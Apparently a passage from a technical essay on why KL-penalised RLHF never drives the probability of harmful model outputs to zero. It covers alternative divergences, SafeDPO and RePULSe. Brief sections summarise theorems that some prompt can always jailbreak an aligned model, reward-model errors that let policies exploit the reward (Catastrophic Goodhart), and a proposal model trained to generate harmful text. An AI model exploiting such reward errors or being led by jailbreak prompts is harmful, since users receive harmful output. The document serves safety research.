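The three policies on the hull of the Public Civility Game show how the two results differ numerically. To simplify, we can treat Ethical, Regimented and Unethical as three responses to a single prompt and assume the reference model gives each a probability of one third. At w = 7.1, their combined values are 2.294, 2.282 and 1.12.

The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel and the shares are proportional to exp(value/β). At β = 1, with Ethical's weight set to 1, Regimented's weight is exp(−0.012) = 0.988 and Unethical's is exp(−1.174) = 0.309. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.297, gives the first row below.

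| β | w | Ethical | Regimented | Unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 43.5% | 43.0% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 53% | 47% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 99.99998% | 0.00002% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵% |

A weight of 7.1 is sufficient in the original game, but with a KL penalty the agent follows a policy other than Ethical nearly half the time, even at β = 0.1. Nearly all of that is Regimented behavior, because Ethical's lead is only 0.012 and the penalty turns a small lead into a small difference in probability.

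Suppose the designer wants all behavior other than Ethical to have a probability of at most one in a million. At β = 0.1, the lead 0.12w − 0.84 must be about 1.38, which is 0.1 × log(1,000,000), so the weight must be about 18.5. Lowering the probability to one in a billion requires a weight of about 24.3. At β = 1, one in a million requires a weight of about 122. A probability of zero would require an infinite lead, which no finite w produces.

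One weight was enough in the original game because following Regimented in a fraction q of episodes produces a task gain and an ethical loss that are both proportional to q. The saving in the KL penalty shrinks more slowly as q falls, roughly as βq log(1/q). For any w, the saving therefore outweighs the loss when q is small enough.

### One step or many

The KL penalty decides the outcome whether the process has one step or many.

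| | No KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A weight above the largest gain per unit of ethical shortfall gives every harmful response zero probability | π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so every response in the reference support remains |
| Many steps, finite process | A large enough ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical | π*(a\|s) ∝ π_ref(a\|s) exp(Q*(s,a)/β), so every action in the reference support remains |

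Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) set out the general form in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, crediting it to earlier work. In each state, the best policy solves a one-step problem with Q*(s,a) in place of the reward. Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, with the later KL penalties included. If the rewards are finite, and either later ones are discounted or the process ends after a fixed number of steps, then Q* is finite and the support proof applies in every state.

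Suppose a two-token response is harmful only if its first token is A and its second is B. The reference model chooses A 10% of the time, and after A it chooses B 10% of the time, so 1% of its responses are harmful. Let w = 1 and β = 0.1.

The calculation starts with the last choice. After A, the tilted probability of B is 0.1 × exp(−10), divided by a normalizing constant of 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−10). This gives about 0.000005. The value of having chosen A is β times the log of that constant, or −0.0105. It is slightly negative because the policy must either risk the penalty or depart from the reference model to avoid it.

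That value then tilts the first choice, lowering the probability of A from 10% to 9.09%. Multiplying this by the probability of B after A gives 0.000046%, the same share that tilting the whole response gave. The policy chooses A slightly less often and avoids B after A, but neither probability reaches zero. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* defines its algorithm for a general discount factor but always uses a factor of 1 for language models, so a penalty at the last token counts in full at the first.

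Lowering β makes the tilted policy more like the policy without a penalty. Zhao notes that as β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the responses with the highest reward among those the reference model supports. At every positive β, the other supported responses keep some probability.

A developer can also leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training of reasoning models without an explicit KL term, on the argument that a large departure from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning. With a finite set of responses, the original guarantee about the optimum then holds again, but the developer loses protection against errors in the reward model. The same paper calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty reward but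 does not correct the fault. If the reward model wrongly gives its highest score to a harmful response, the optimal policy without a penalty will produce only that response.

### Penalties that allow exact zeros

A designer who wants to stay near the reference model can replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance. Many of them have the form

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

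where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. These are the f-divergences. The ratio t = π(y)/π_ref(y) is 1 if a response has kept its reference probability and 0 if the policy has removed it. The KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t.

Whether a finite reward can remove a response depends on f′(0), the slope of f as t falls to zero. Latham and Moharrami prove that if f is strictly convex and the reference model has full support, the best policy is

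π(y) = π_ref(y) ψ((r(y) − τ)/β)

Here τ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and ψ is the inverse of the slope f′, except that it equals zero for any input at or below a finite f′(0). A response therefore receives a probability of exactly zero if

(r(y) − τ)/β ≤ f′(0)

A low enough reward satisfies this condition if f′(0) is finite, but no finite reward does if f′(0) is minus infinity. The next table applies this test to five divergences. Go and colleagues list the functions and slopes for four of them, but they use these divergences to fit a model to a target distribution, not as penalties.

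| Divergence | f(t) | f(0) | f′(0) | Exact zeros possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), as in RLHF | t log t | 0 | −∞ | No |
| KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL | −log t | ∞ | −∞ | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log[2t/(t+1)] + log[2/(t+1)] | 0.69 | −∞ | No |
| Pearson | (t − 1)² | 1 | −2 | Yes |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

A finite f(0) is not enough for a penalty to allow exact zeros in the optimal policy. The RLHF penalty and Jensen–Shannon both have finite f(0), so the penalty for removing a response is finite, but neither allows exact zeros. The forward KL is stricter still, because removing a response makes the penalty infinite.

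Under Pearson's divergence, the solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max{0, 1 + (r(y) − τ)/(2β)}

The exponential has become a straight line that stops at zero. In the 1% example, with p the harmful share of the reference model, the policy keeps a harmful share of

p − w p(1 − p)/(2β)

until this reaches zero at w = 2β/(1 − p). For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202. Any larger penalty also gives exactly zero. The results for several penalties are as follows.

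| w | KL penalty | Forward KL | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.50% | 0.505% |
| 0.2 | 0.14% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000046% | 0.09% | 0 |

Under the forward KL, harm falls only roughly as 1/w once w is large, far more slowly than under the RLHF penalty. Pearson's divergence leaves more harm than the RLHF penalty at w = 0.1 but removes all of it once w is a little larger. Total variation leaves the full 1% if w is below β and none if w is above β. At w = β, every share between zero and 1% is equally good. The solution is not unique there because total variation is not strictly convex, and the proposition does not cover this penalty.

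Latham and Moharrami also solve a family of power divergences, each with an exponent α, that approach KL as α approaches 1. For α above 1, f′(0) is −1/(α − 1). In the 1% example at β = 0.1, the penalty needed for an exact zero is about 0.1 at α = 2, 1 at α = 1.1 and 10 at α = 1.01, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. For α between 0 and 1, f′(0) is minus infinity and exact zeros are impossible, as they are under KL.

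### Sparse policies in practice

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, found the corresponding condition for multi-step processes. A sparse policy gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. They add a bonus for random behavior instead of a penalty for leaving a reference model, so the signs are reversed. If the bonus has an infinite slope at zero probability, the policy keeps every action. If the slope is finite, the policy can drop actions whose value falls below a threshold. They were motivated partly by safety, because a softmax policy keeps even terrible actions available.

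Their results also show that a finite slope makes zeros possible but does not ensure them, because a strong enough regularizer spreads probability over every action, so the designer still has to choose the strength and the penalty together. They also show that if one regularizer allows zeros and another does not, no positive combination of the two does. A developer who used Pearson's divergence but kept a small KL term for stability would again give positive probability to every harmful response in the reference support.

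The threshold also varies from prompt to prompt. Under Pearson's divergence it is 2β/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reference model answers the prompt harmfully. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 20 when p is 0.99. A guarantee for all prompts therefore needs an upper limit on p, and the penalty must also outweigh anything a harmful response gains on the task. The formula removes any response with a low enough reward, whether or not it is harmful, so a harmless but clumsy response may disappear while a harmful one that the judge misses may stay.

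There is some evidence that agents can learn with such penalties. *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) replaced the KL divergence in an existing algorithm with a generalized version that has a parameter q. The paper tested q = 2, where the generalized version equals Pearson's divergence. The new algorithm significantly outperformed the KL version across 35 Atari games. However, it measured the distance from the previous policy, which changes during training, and it relied on approximations. Earlier methods that used a related entropy bonus to produce sparse policies had often done worse than existing methods. None of these results show how a language model would behave under the same penalty.

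Exact zeros also make training harder to analyze. Labbi and colleagues prove convergence for a broad class of divergences, but they require f′(0) to be minus infinity and exclude power divergences with α above 1, because the resulting policies are sparse and no longer change smoothly with their parameters. Changing the divergence changes the optimum, but an ordinary softmax network still gives every token a positive probability.

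### Responses of unlimited length

Dropping the KL penalty restores the guarantee only if the process is finite, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* assumes. With infinitely many policies, the ratio of task gain to ethical shortfall may have no maximum, so there may be no finite weight large enough.

Unlimited response length can make every finite weight insufficient even without a KL penalty. Suppose a judge scores harm as the fraction of sentences in a response that break a rule, and a forbidden sentence always adds 1 to the task reward. With an ethical weight of w, one violation in a response of n sentences incurs a penalty of w/n, so it raises the objective whenever n exceeds w. If responses have a maximum of 1,000 sentences, any weight above 1,000 rules out the violation. With no maximum, the violation raises the objective at any finite weight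 if the response is long enough.

Limiting response length or using a different score solves this. If every harmful response receives a penalty of at least 1 regardless of its length, and the task reward can vary by at most G, any weight above G is enough.

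## Setting a finite penalty and calculating the harm that remains

No finite penalty reduces the probability of harm to zero under the usual RLHF objective, but a developer may accept one harmful response in a billion. We can use the tilted solution to calculate the penalty this requires. Let C be the amount the developer subtracts from the reward of every harmful response. C is the same quantity as w in the 1% example.

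### The odds of harm

The odds of harm are the probability of a harmful response divided by the probability of a safe one, so a 1% chance of harm means odds of 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. Odds are convenient because the normalizing constant Z cancels. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) states the tilted solution without Z, which is all that this calculation needs. If safe and harmful responses have otherwise equal rewards, then

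odds after training = reference odds × exp(−C/β)

With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this gives the 0.000046% found earlier, or about 460 harmful responses in a billion.

To find the penalty for a tolerated probability ε, let p be the reference probability of harm and solve for C:

C = β ln[p/(1 − p)] + β ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

For β = 0.1, p = 0.01 and a target probability of one in a trillion, the two terms are −0.46 and 2.76, so C is about 2.3. Once harm is rare, each further halving of its probability requires increasing C by β ln 2, or about 0.07, and each tenfold reduction requires increasing it by about 0.23, however low the probability already is.

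The penalty needed scales with β. At β = 0.5, reaching a probability of one in a trillion requires C = 11.5 instead of 2.3. Whether that is a large penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct with β = 0.2 and rewards from about −7 to 7, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with β = 2 and rewards usually from −10 to 10. For SmolLM, the range of rewards is 70 times β, so moving a response from the top of the range to the bottom multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by exp(−70), or 4 × 10⁻³¹. For Llama, the range is wider but only 10 times β, so the same move multiplies the odds by 0.000045, which is a much weaker suppression of bad responses.

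### A bound for unequal rewards

Harmful responses may also score higher on the task. If each scores g more than a safe response, the net penalty is C − g. With g = 1, a penalty of 1 leaves the model giving harmful responses 1% of the time, as it did before training.

Developers rarely know this gain for every response. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove a bound that requires only the range of the task reward, from r_min to r_max, and a number δ such that safe responses have a total reference probability of at least δ on every prompt. The optimal policy's probability of harm is then at most ε on every prompt if

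C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β ln[(1 − δ)/δ] + β ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

The proof takes the worst case on both sides. Harmful responses contribute at most (1 − δ) exp((r_max − C)/β) to Z, and safe ones contribute at least δ exp(r_min/β). The odds of harm are therefore at most

[(1 − δ)/δ] × exp((r_max − r_min − C)/β)

Requiring this to be at most ε/(1 − ε) and taking logarithms gives the bound. The first two formulas in the published proof omit the division of C by β, but the later steps and the result include it.

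Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and the developer tolerates one harmful response in a billion. The three terms are 1, 0.46 and 2.07, so a penalty of about 3.5 is enough. The 1 offsets the largest task-reward advantage a harmful response could have. The 0.46 allows for a prompt on which the reference model is harmful 99% of the time.

The bound is exact only if, on the worst prompt, every harmful response has the highest reward and every safe one the lowest. Usually it gives a larger C than necessary. In the 1% example with equal rewards, C = 1.61 already reduces the probability of harm to one in a billion, and C = 3.53 would reduce it to about five in a billion billion.

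Kim and colleagues call the assumption about δ mild because a safe refusal is always possible. A softmax model gives some refusal a positive probability on every prompt, and there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a positive δ exists. Nobody can find its value by checking every prompt, but a wrong guess doesn't change the penalty much, because the penalty depends on δ only through its logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the penalty in the example from 3.5 to 4.5.

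The range of the reward can matter much more. With the same δ and ε, the SmolLM set-up would need a penalty of about 19 and the Llama set-up about 71. These figures hold only if the rewards stay within the ranges Zhao and colleagues observed. A developer who relied on the bound would have to cap the reward to ensure this.

### The case for ignoring what remains

Support preservation can look like a technicality because the probability of a harmful response falls exponentially as the penalty C grows. At β = 0.1, setting C to 5 reduces that probability from 1% to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A service that answered such prompts a billion times a day would produce a harmful response once every 1.4 trillion years, on average. No test could distinguish this policy from one with a true zero, and some other part of the system would surely fail first. The penalty also leaves the relative probabilities of the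 safe responses unchanged. A developer who wants a still lower probability of harm can set C to 10.

The arithmetic is correct, and if a deployed model matched the tilted solution with C = 5, its remaining harm would be negligible. But the calculation assumes a known reference probability of harm, a judge that recognizes every harmful response and a training run that reaches the optimum.

### How the remainder depends on the prompt

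On a prompt with a 99% reference probability of harm, a penalty of C = 1 reduces that probability to 0.45%, as calculated earlier. The penalty divides the odds of harm by the same factor on every prompt, so a prompt with higher odds under the reference model still has higher odds, by the same ratio. The penalties needed at β = 0.1 with otherwise equal rewards are as follows.

| Reference probability of harm | One in a million | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
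|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| 99% | 1.84 | 2.53 | 3.22 |
| 99.9999% | 2.76 | 3.45 | 4.14 |

Training also concentrates the remaining harm on the worst prompts. Suppose the reference model is harmful 99% of the time on one prompt in a thousand and 1% of the time on the rest. Before training, the rare prompts account for 9% of all harmful responses. After training with C = 1, they account for 91%, and about 4,900 responses in a billion are harmful, compared with about 460 if the reference model had been harmful 1% of the time on every prompt. A developer who measured harm only on ordinary prompts would miss most of it.

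A larger penalty can offset these differences, so they don't refute the argument for ignoring the remaining harm. If the reference probability of harm rises from 1% to 99%, the penalty needed to keep harm at the same level rises by only 0.92. With C = 5, the safe responses to a prompt would need a total reference probability below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ before the probability of harm reached one in a million. The argument's weakness is that developers train on a sample of prompts, and nothing ensures that the policy matches the tilted solution on the others.

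In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues treat a trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. They prove that if the bad component has any positive weight and is different enough from the good one, some prompt makes the whole model behave badly. The prompt length that suffices grows only with the logarithm of one over that weight.

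But even if a penalty makes the weight of the bad component exponentially smaller, the length in the theorem grows only in proportion to C/β. Wolf and colleagues estimated possible weights for Llama models at between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Under their theorem, even a component with the smallest of these weights is reachable. The estimates are rough because the team couldn't extract the components from a real model and used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins.

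Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible* with a different statistical framework. They show that a pretrained model imitates harmful behavior in its training data. They then derive a lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak, in which a prompt leads an aligned model into harmful behavior, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely. They also propose a modified RLHF objective that makes safe responses more likely. It outperformed ordinary RLHF on two sets of safety tests without lowering scores on a general benchmark.

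The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is compatible with the SafeDPO bound, which limits harm on every prompt at once, because the bound describes only the exact optimum. The theorem assumes a mixture in which training has made bad behavior rare overall without removing it from every context. A policy that kept harm below one in a billion on every prompt could not be such a mixture, since no prompt would make it behave badly. Wolf and colleagues cite the jailbreaks of ChatGPT as evidence that their description fits real models. The jailbreaks are good evidence that RLHF as practiced fell short of the optimum on some prompts, but they don't establish the mixture assumption.

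### Harmful responses that the reward model misses

A penalty applies only to responses that the reward model or judge detects as harmful. Suppose that in the 1% example the judge misses one part in a hundred of the harmful probability, leaving 0.01% of reference responses harmful but unpenalized. If these responses score the same as safe ones, about 0.0101% of the trained model's responses, or 101,000 in a billion, will be harmful however large C is. Reducing the rate to one in a billion would require a judge that misses no more than about one part in ten million of the harmful probability.

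Judges are nowhere near this accurate, as their disagreements show. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a method whose exact optimum assigns zero probability to unsafe responses. An automated judge rated about 97% of the model's responses safe, and GPT-4 rated 100% safe. Human annotators gave its responses to 100 of the test questions a safety score of 0.943. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions, but when the uncertainty is several percentage points, a calculated probability of one in a billion is meaningless as an estimate of real harm.

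More harm remains if the missed responses score higher than the safe ones, because the same exponential that makes a penalty effective then increases their odds. If the missed responses in the example score 1 higher than the safe responses, tilting multiplies their odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and their share rises from 0.01% to 69%. An advantage of 0.5 raises it to 1.5%. A larger C makes no difference in either case. A smaller β strengthens the penalty on recognized harm, but it also makes missed responses more likely when they score higher than the safe ones.

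Even a strong KL penalty may not protect against errors of this sort. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. It calls an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but no more true utility than that model. Such a policy gives responses with a reward above some high value t only about c/t of the time, for a constant c. This adds roughly c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. The tilted solution does not exist in this case, because Z is infinite.

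If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility in the same model can grow without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for responses that the larger model would overrate. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be about 1.3, so the optimal policy would almost never give such a response.

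These results are reassuring about the worst case but not about harm that the judge misses. By the paper's own account, errors are probably not independent of true utility in practice, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. Strictly speaking, a finite set of responses cannot have a heavy-tailed reward, though a model can come close enough for the argument to matter. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case but not missed harm, since missed responses rise to 69% in the example even though no response earns more than 1.

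### Training that stops short of the optimum

A policy can score very close to the optimum and still give harmful responses far more often than the tilted solution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the tilted solution is optimal, and it follows from that proof that a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the tilted solution. In the 1% example with C = 1 and β = 0.1, the shortfalls are as follows.

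| Probability of harm | Harmful responses in a billion | Shortfall in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046% (optimum) | 460 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 |

A run that came within 0.0007 of the maximum would look finished by any ordinary measure, yet it could leave more than 2,000 times the calculated harm. Zhao and colleagues use the same identity to justify measuring closeness to the optimum by average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. They plot the rate of bad outputs separately, which the table shows is necessary.

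Standard algorithms also have trouble closing the gap, because they learn from bad responses only when the policy produces them. In the 1% example with C = 1, an optimal policy would produce a harmful response about once in 2.2 million attempts, so a run that sampled a million responses to the prompt would probably draw no harmful ones near the end of training.

### Training directly against rare bad outputs

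Zhao and colleagues presented a way around this problem at NeurIPS 2025. Their method, RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), is the one that sharply reduced the probability of swear words in their DistilGPT2 experiment.

RePULSe trains a second language model, called the proposal, to produce bad responses. Its target is the current policy tilted toward low reward, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−b × r), where r is the reward and b is positive. Low-reward responses become more common in the target, but those that the policy would almost never give remain relatively rare. At each step, the algorithm draws responses from the proposal, reweights them to match the target more closely, and lowers the policy's probability of giving them. A standard reinforcement learning update keeps the average reward up. The proposal keeps learning alongside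 the policy, so it can find the bad responses that remain likely as the policy changes.

An earlier version applied an ordinary reinforcement learning update to the bad responses, using their own average reward as the baseline. This backfired because the update raised the probability of any bad response that scored above that average. The final version lowers the probability of all bad responses.

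The team tested RePULSe on two small models, training each on 20,000 prompts that mixed ordinary requests with adversarial ones.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs averaged | 10 | 5 |

The experiments compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler algorithm), and a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts an extra, exponentially growing amount from low rewards. They also included a version of RePULSe that used the policy as its own proposal. Each RePULSe step takes about twice as much computation, so the main comparison gave every method the same number of samples but RePULSe half as many policy updates. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs, though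 for SmolLM the improvement appeared where bad outputs were rarest. The advantage was larger when all methods had the same number of updates.

The bad-output rates in these experiments were far higher than one in a billion. Zhao and colleagues also compared the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. They chose those fractions so that the responses would score about as badly as those below the thresholds, which suggests bad-output rates of very roughly one in 10,000 for SmolLM and three in 1,000 for Llama. The experiments support the idea that targeted training helps with rare failures, but they didn't test whether it helps with much rarer ones.

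The thresholds also show how a judge can miss harm. After reading samples, the team set them low so that nonsense and irrelevant answers would not count as bad. They acknowledge that the low thresholds miss some undesirable responses.

The support result also applies to RePULSe. When the team added a KL penalty to the DistilGPT2 experiment, β = 0.1 and β = 1 changed little, but β = 10 produced a clear trade-off between return and bad outputs. The team attributes this trade-off to the harm that remains in the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Near the optimum, RePULSe can reduce harm further only because its extra loss changes the training objective.

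RePULSe also showed some evidence of greater robustness. The team used an automatic search to alter ten held-out prompts so they would provoke bad outputs, then drew 1,000 responses to each and counted a prompt as a failure if any response scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to fail less often than the other methods, but ten prompts is a small sample.

RePULSe's advantage depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, which take longer to converge, RePULSe after two passes through the data did much worse than the standard methods after four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform them eventually with more computation, but have not shown this for the larger settings. They also warn that a reference model that rarely gives bad responses may give the proposal too little to learn from, which is a serious limitation for anyone aiming for a bad-response rate of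 one in a billion. A capable proposal would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it is deliberately trained to produce harmful responses.

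## Raising the penalty without bound

Under the usual objective, every finite penalty C leaves some probability of harm. As C grows, the optimal policy approaches one that never gives a harmful response, if the reference model can give a safe one. SafeDPO (Kim et al., ICLR 2026) trains a model directly toward that limit. Its models did well in tests, but a softmax network cannot reach the limit in a finite number of updates.

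### The hard-constrained optimum

For a single prompt, we can split the normalizing constant into a part from safe responses and a part from harmful ones, leaving the penalty out of both:

Z_safe = Σ_{safe y} π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z_harm = Σ_{harmful y} π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

With a penalty of C, the optimal policy's probability of harm is

h(C) = Z_harm exp(−C/β) / [Z_safe + Z_harm exp(−C/β)]

If Z_safe is positive, h(C) approaches zero as C grows, and the probability of each safe response approaches

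π_hard(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_safe

As the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy approaches the hard-constrained optimum π_hard, which is the tilted reference distribution restricted to safe responses and rescaled. π_hard maximizes the objective among all policies that never give a harmful response, because for any such policy π the objective equals β log Z_safe − β KL(π‖π_hard), which is highest when π equals π_hard.

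Suppose the reference model refuses 60% of the time, gives a safe and useful answer 39% of the time and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. The task rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and β = 0.1.

| Penalty C | Refusal | Useful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 36.1% | 63.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 36.1% | 63.9% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 36.1% | 63.9% | 0.000000009% |
| Limit | 36.1% | 63.9% | 0 |

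The useful answer is 1.77 times as likely as the refusal in every row, because the penalty doesn't affect the relative probabilities of safe responses. The optimal policy at a finite C therefore follows the hard-constrained optimum with probability 1 − h(C) and gives a harmful response otherwise. The total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses, is h(C). Kim and colleagues prove convergence by showing that this distance shrinks to zero.

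### When the reference model has no safe response

The limit requires Z_safe to be positive, meaning that the reference model must give some safe response a positive probability. If it doesn't, the optimal policy is entirely harmful at every finite C and in the limit. If harmful responses instead get a reward of minus infinity, no optimal policy exists on that prompt, because a policy that stays within the reference support has an average reward of minus infinity and one that leaves it has an infinite KL penalty. The formula for π_hard then becomes zero divided by zero.

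The SafeDPO bound requires a slightly stronger condition, a single lower limit δ on the safe probability across all prompts. Without it, harm would still vanish on each prompt as C grows, but no single value of C would keep harm low on all of them. If, for every n, some prompt had a safe probability of 10⁻ⁿ, then at any finite C the responses to some prompts would still be almost entirely harmful.

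The same condition matters when developers collect training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a method that samples several responses to each prompt and discards the prompt if none of them is safe. If the model answers a prompt harmfully 99% of the time, for example, a method that draws eight samples would have a 92% chance of discarding that prompt. Developers would then lose most of the prompts on which the model needs the most training.

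### An infinite penalty and a very large one

A harmful response with a reward of minus infinity has a weight of exp(−∞), which is exactly zero. Any finite penalty, however large, leaves the weight positive. As the penalty grows, every policy in the sequence therefore has the same support as the reference model, and only the limiting policy has smaller support.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use a reward of minus infinity. Any policy that still gave harmful responses would have an average reward of minus infinity, whether it gave them once in a billion responses or always, so the objective would not favor the safer of two such policies.

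A very large finite penalty C also causes problems in training. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study a family of training losses that contain the factor exp(C) or exp(−C) for any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. When C is large, this factor explodes or vanishes, which makes training unstable. They tested penalties from 5 to 50 on a small Qwen model and found the best balance of safety and helpfulness at 30. From 40 upward, the model became more cautious but no safer. In the exact solution, by contrast, harm always falls as C rises.

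### How SafeDPO works

SafeDPO avoids the infinite number by changing the training data instead of the reward. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rearranges the tilted solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Let g be the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

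g = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here y_w is the preferred response, or winner, and y_l is the rejected one, or loser. The policy's implied reward gap between them is βg. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry model and minimizes −log σ(βg), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Kim and colleagues start with pairs of responses in which people have marked the more helpful one and labeled each as safe or unsafe. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity and leave the other rewards unchanged, which makes the hard-constrained optimum the exact solution. They then work out which preferences the new rewards would produce.

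If both responses are safe, the pair stays as it is. If only one is safe, the reward gap is infinite and the safe response is preferred with probability 1, so the algorithm swaps the two responses if the raters found the unsafe one more helpful. If both are unsafe, the gap is −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined. The algorithm discards these pairs, since the optimal policy would never give either response.

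Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss with one addition, a safety margin Δ:

−log σ(βg − Δ)

The margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and is meant to keep the updates large. Update size is proportional to σ(Δ − βg), so at an implied gap βg of 5, an update has 0.7% of its maximum size without a margin but 99.3% with Δ = 10. With that margin, updates fall to half size only when the implied gap reaches 10. At β = 0.1, the policy has by then divided the unsafe response's odds relative to the safe one by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

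The margin doesn't change the optimum, because an infinite gap minus a finite margin is still infinite. But this holds only for the swapped data. Nguyen and colleagues show that when the pairs are in their original order, the same loss has the finite-penalty solution with C equal to the margin, which leaves some harm. Swapping removes the finite solution because the safe response is then preferred in every mixed pair.

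### What SafeDPO achieved

Kim and colleagues trained their main model, a version of Alpaca, on about 27,000 pairs, with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. They compared it with the reference model, other versions of DPO, and Safe RLHF, which limits average harm instead of forbidding it. Training their policy took 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took almost ten hours, including training its reward and cost models.

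| Model | Safe, by a cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Safe, by human raters | Helpful, by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 37.6% | 43.4% | – | – |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 49.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 0.943 | 0.499 |

Deleting the pairs with an unsafe winner instead of swapping them (third row) barely improves on the reference model, so most of SafeDPO's gain must come from training against unsafe responses. The margin may also matter more than Kim and colleagues suggest. When they added a margin of 10 to DPO trained on harmlessness preferences, the share of safe responses rose from 77% to 94%, close to SafeDPO's result.

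The 100% figure depends on the judge. The cost model classified 25 of SafeDPO's 798 responses as unsafe, but GPT-4 scored all 25 above five out of ten, which counted as safe. The human ratings do not distinguish SafeDPO from Safe RLHF, because the difference of 0.011 amounts to about two of the 200 responses rated from each model. The raters also found both models much less helpful than the reference model, partly because they were instructed to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked.

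Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested SafeDPO on eight other models with four sets of malicious prompts. The rate of unsafe output ranged from 0.6% to 8.0% across the 32 combinations. They were promoting a rival method, and they trained for one pass through the data instead of three, using compressed weights. Their results may therefore understate what SafeDPO can do, but they are still a reason not to assume that the 100% will carry over to another model.

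### Why a trained model stays above zero

A softmax with finite logits cannot match the hard-constrained optimum, which gives harmful responses zero probability, because it gives every response a positive probability. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) notes that one option gets all the probability only if the scores of the others tend to minus infinity.

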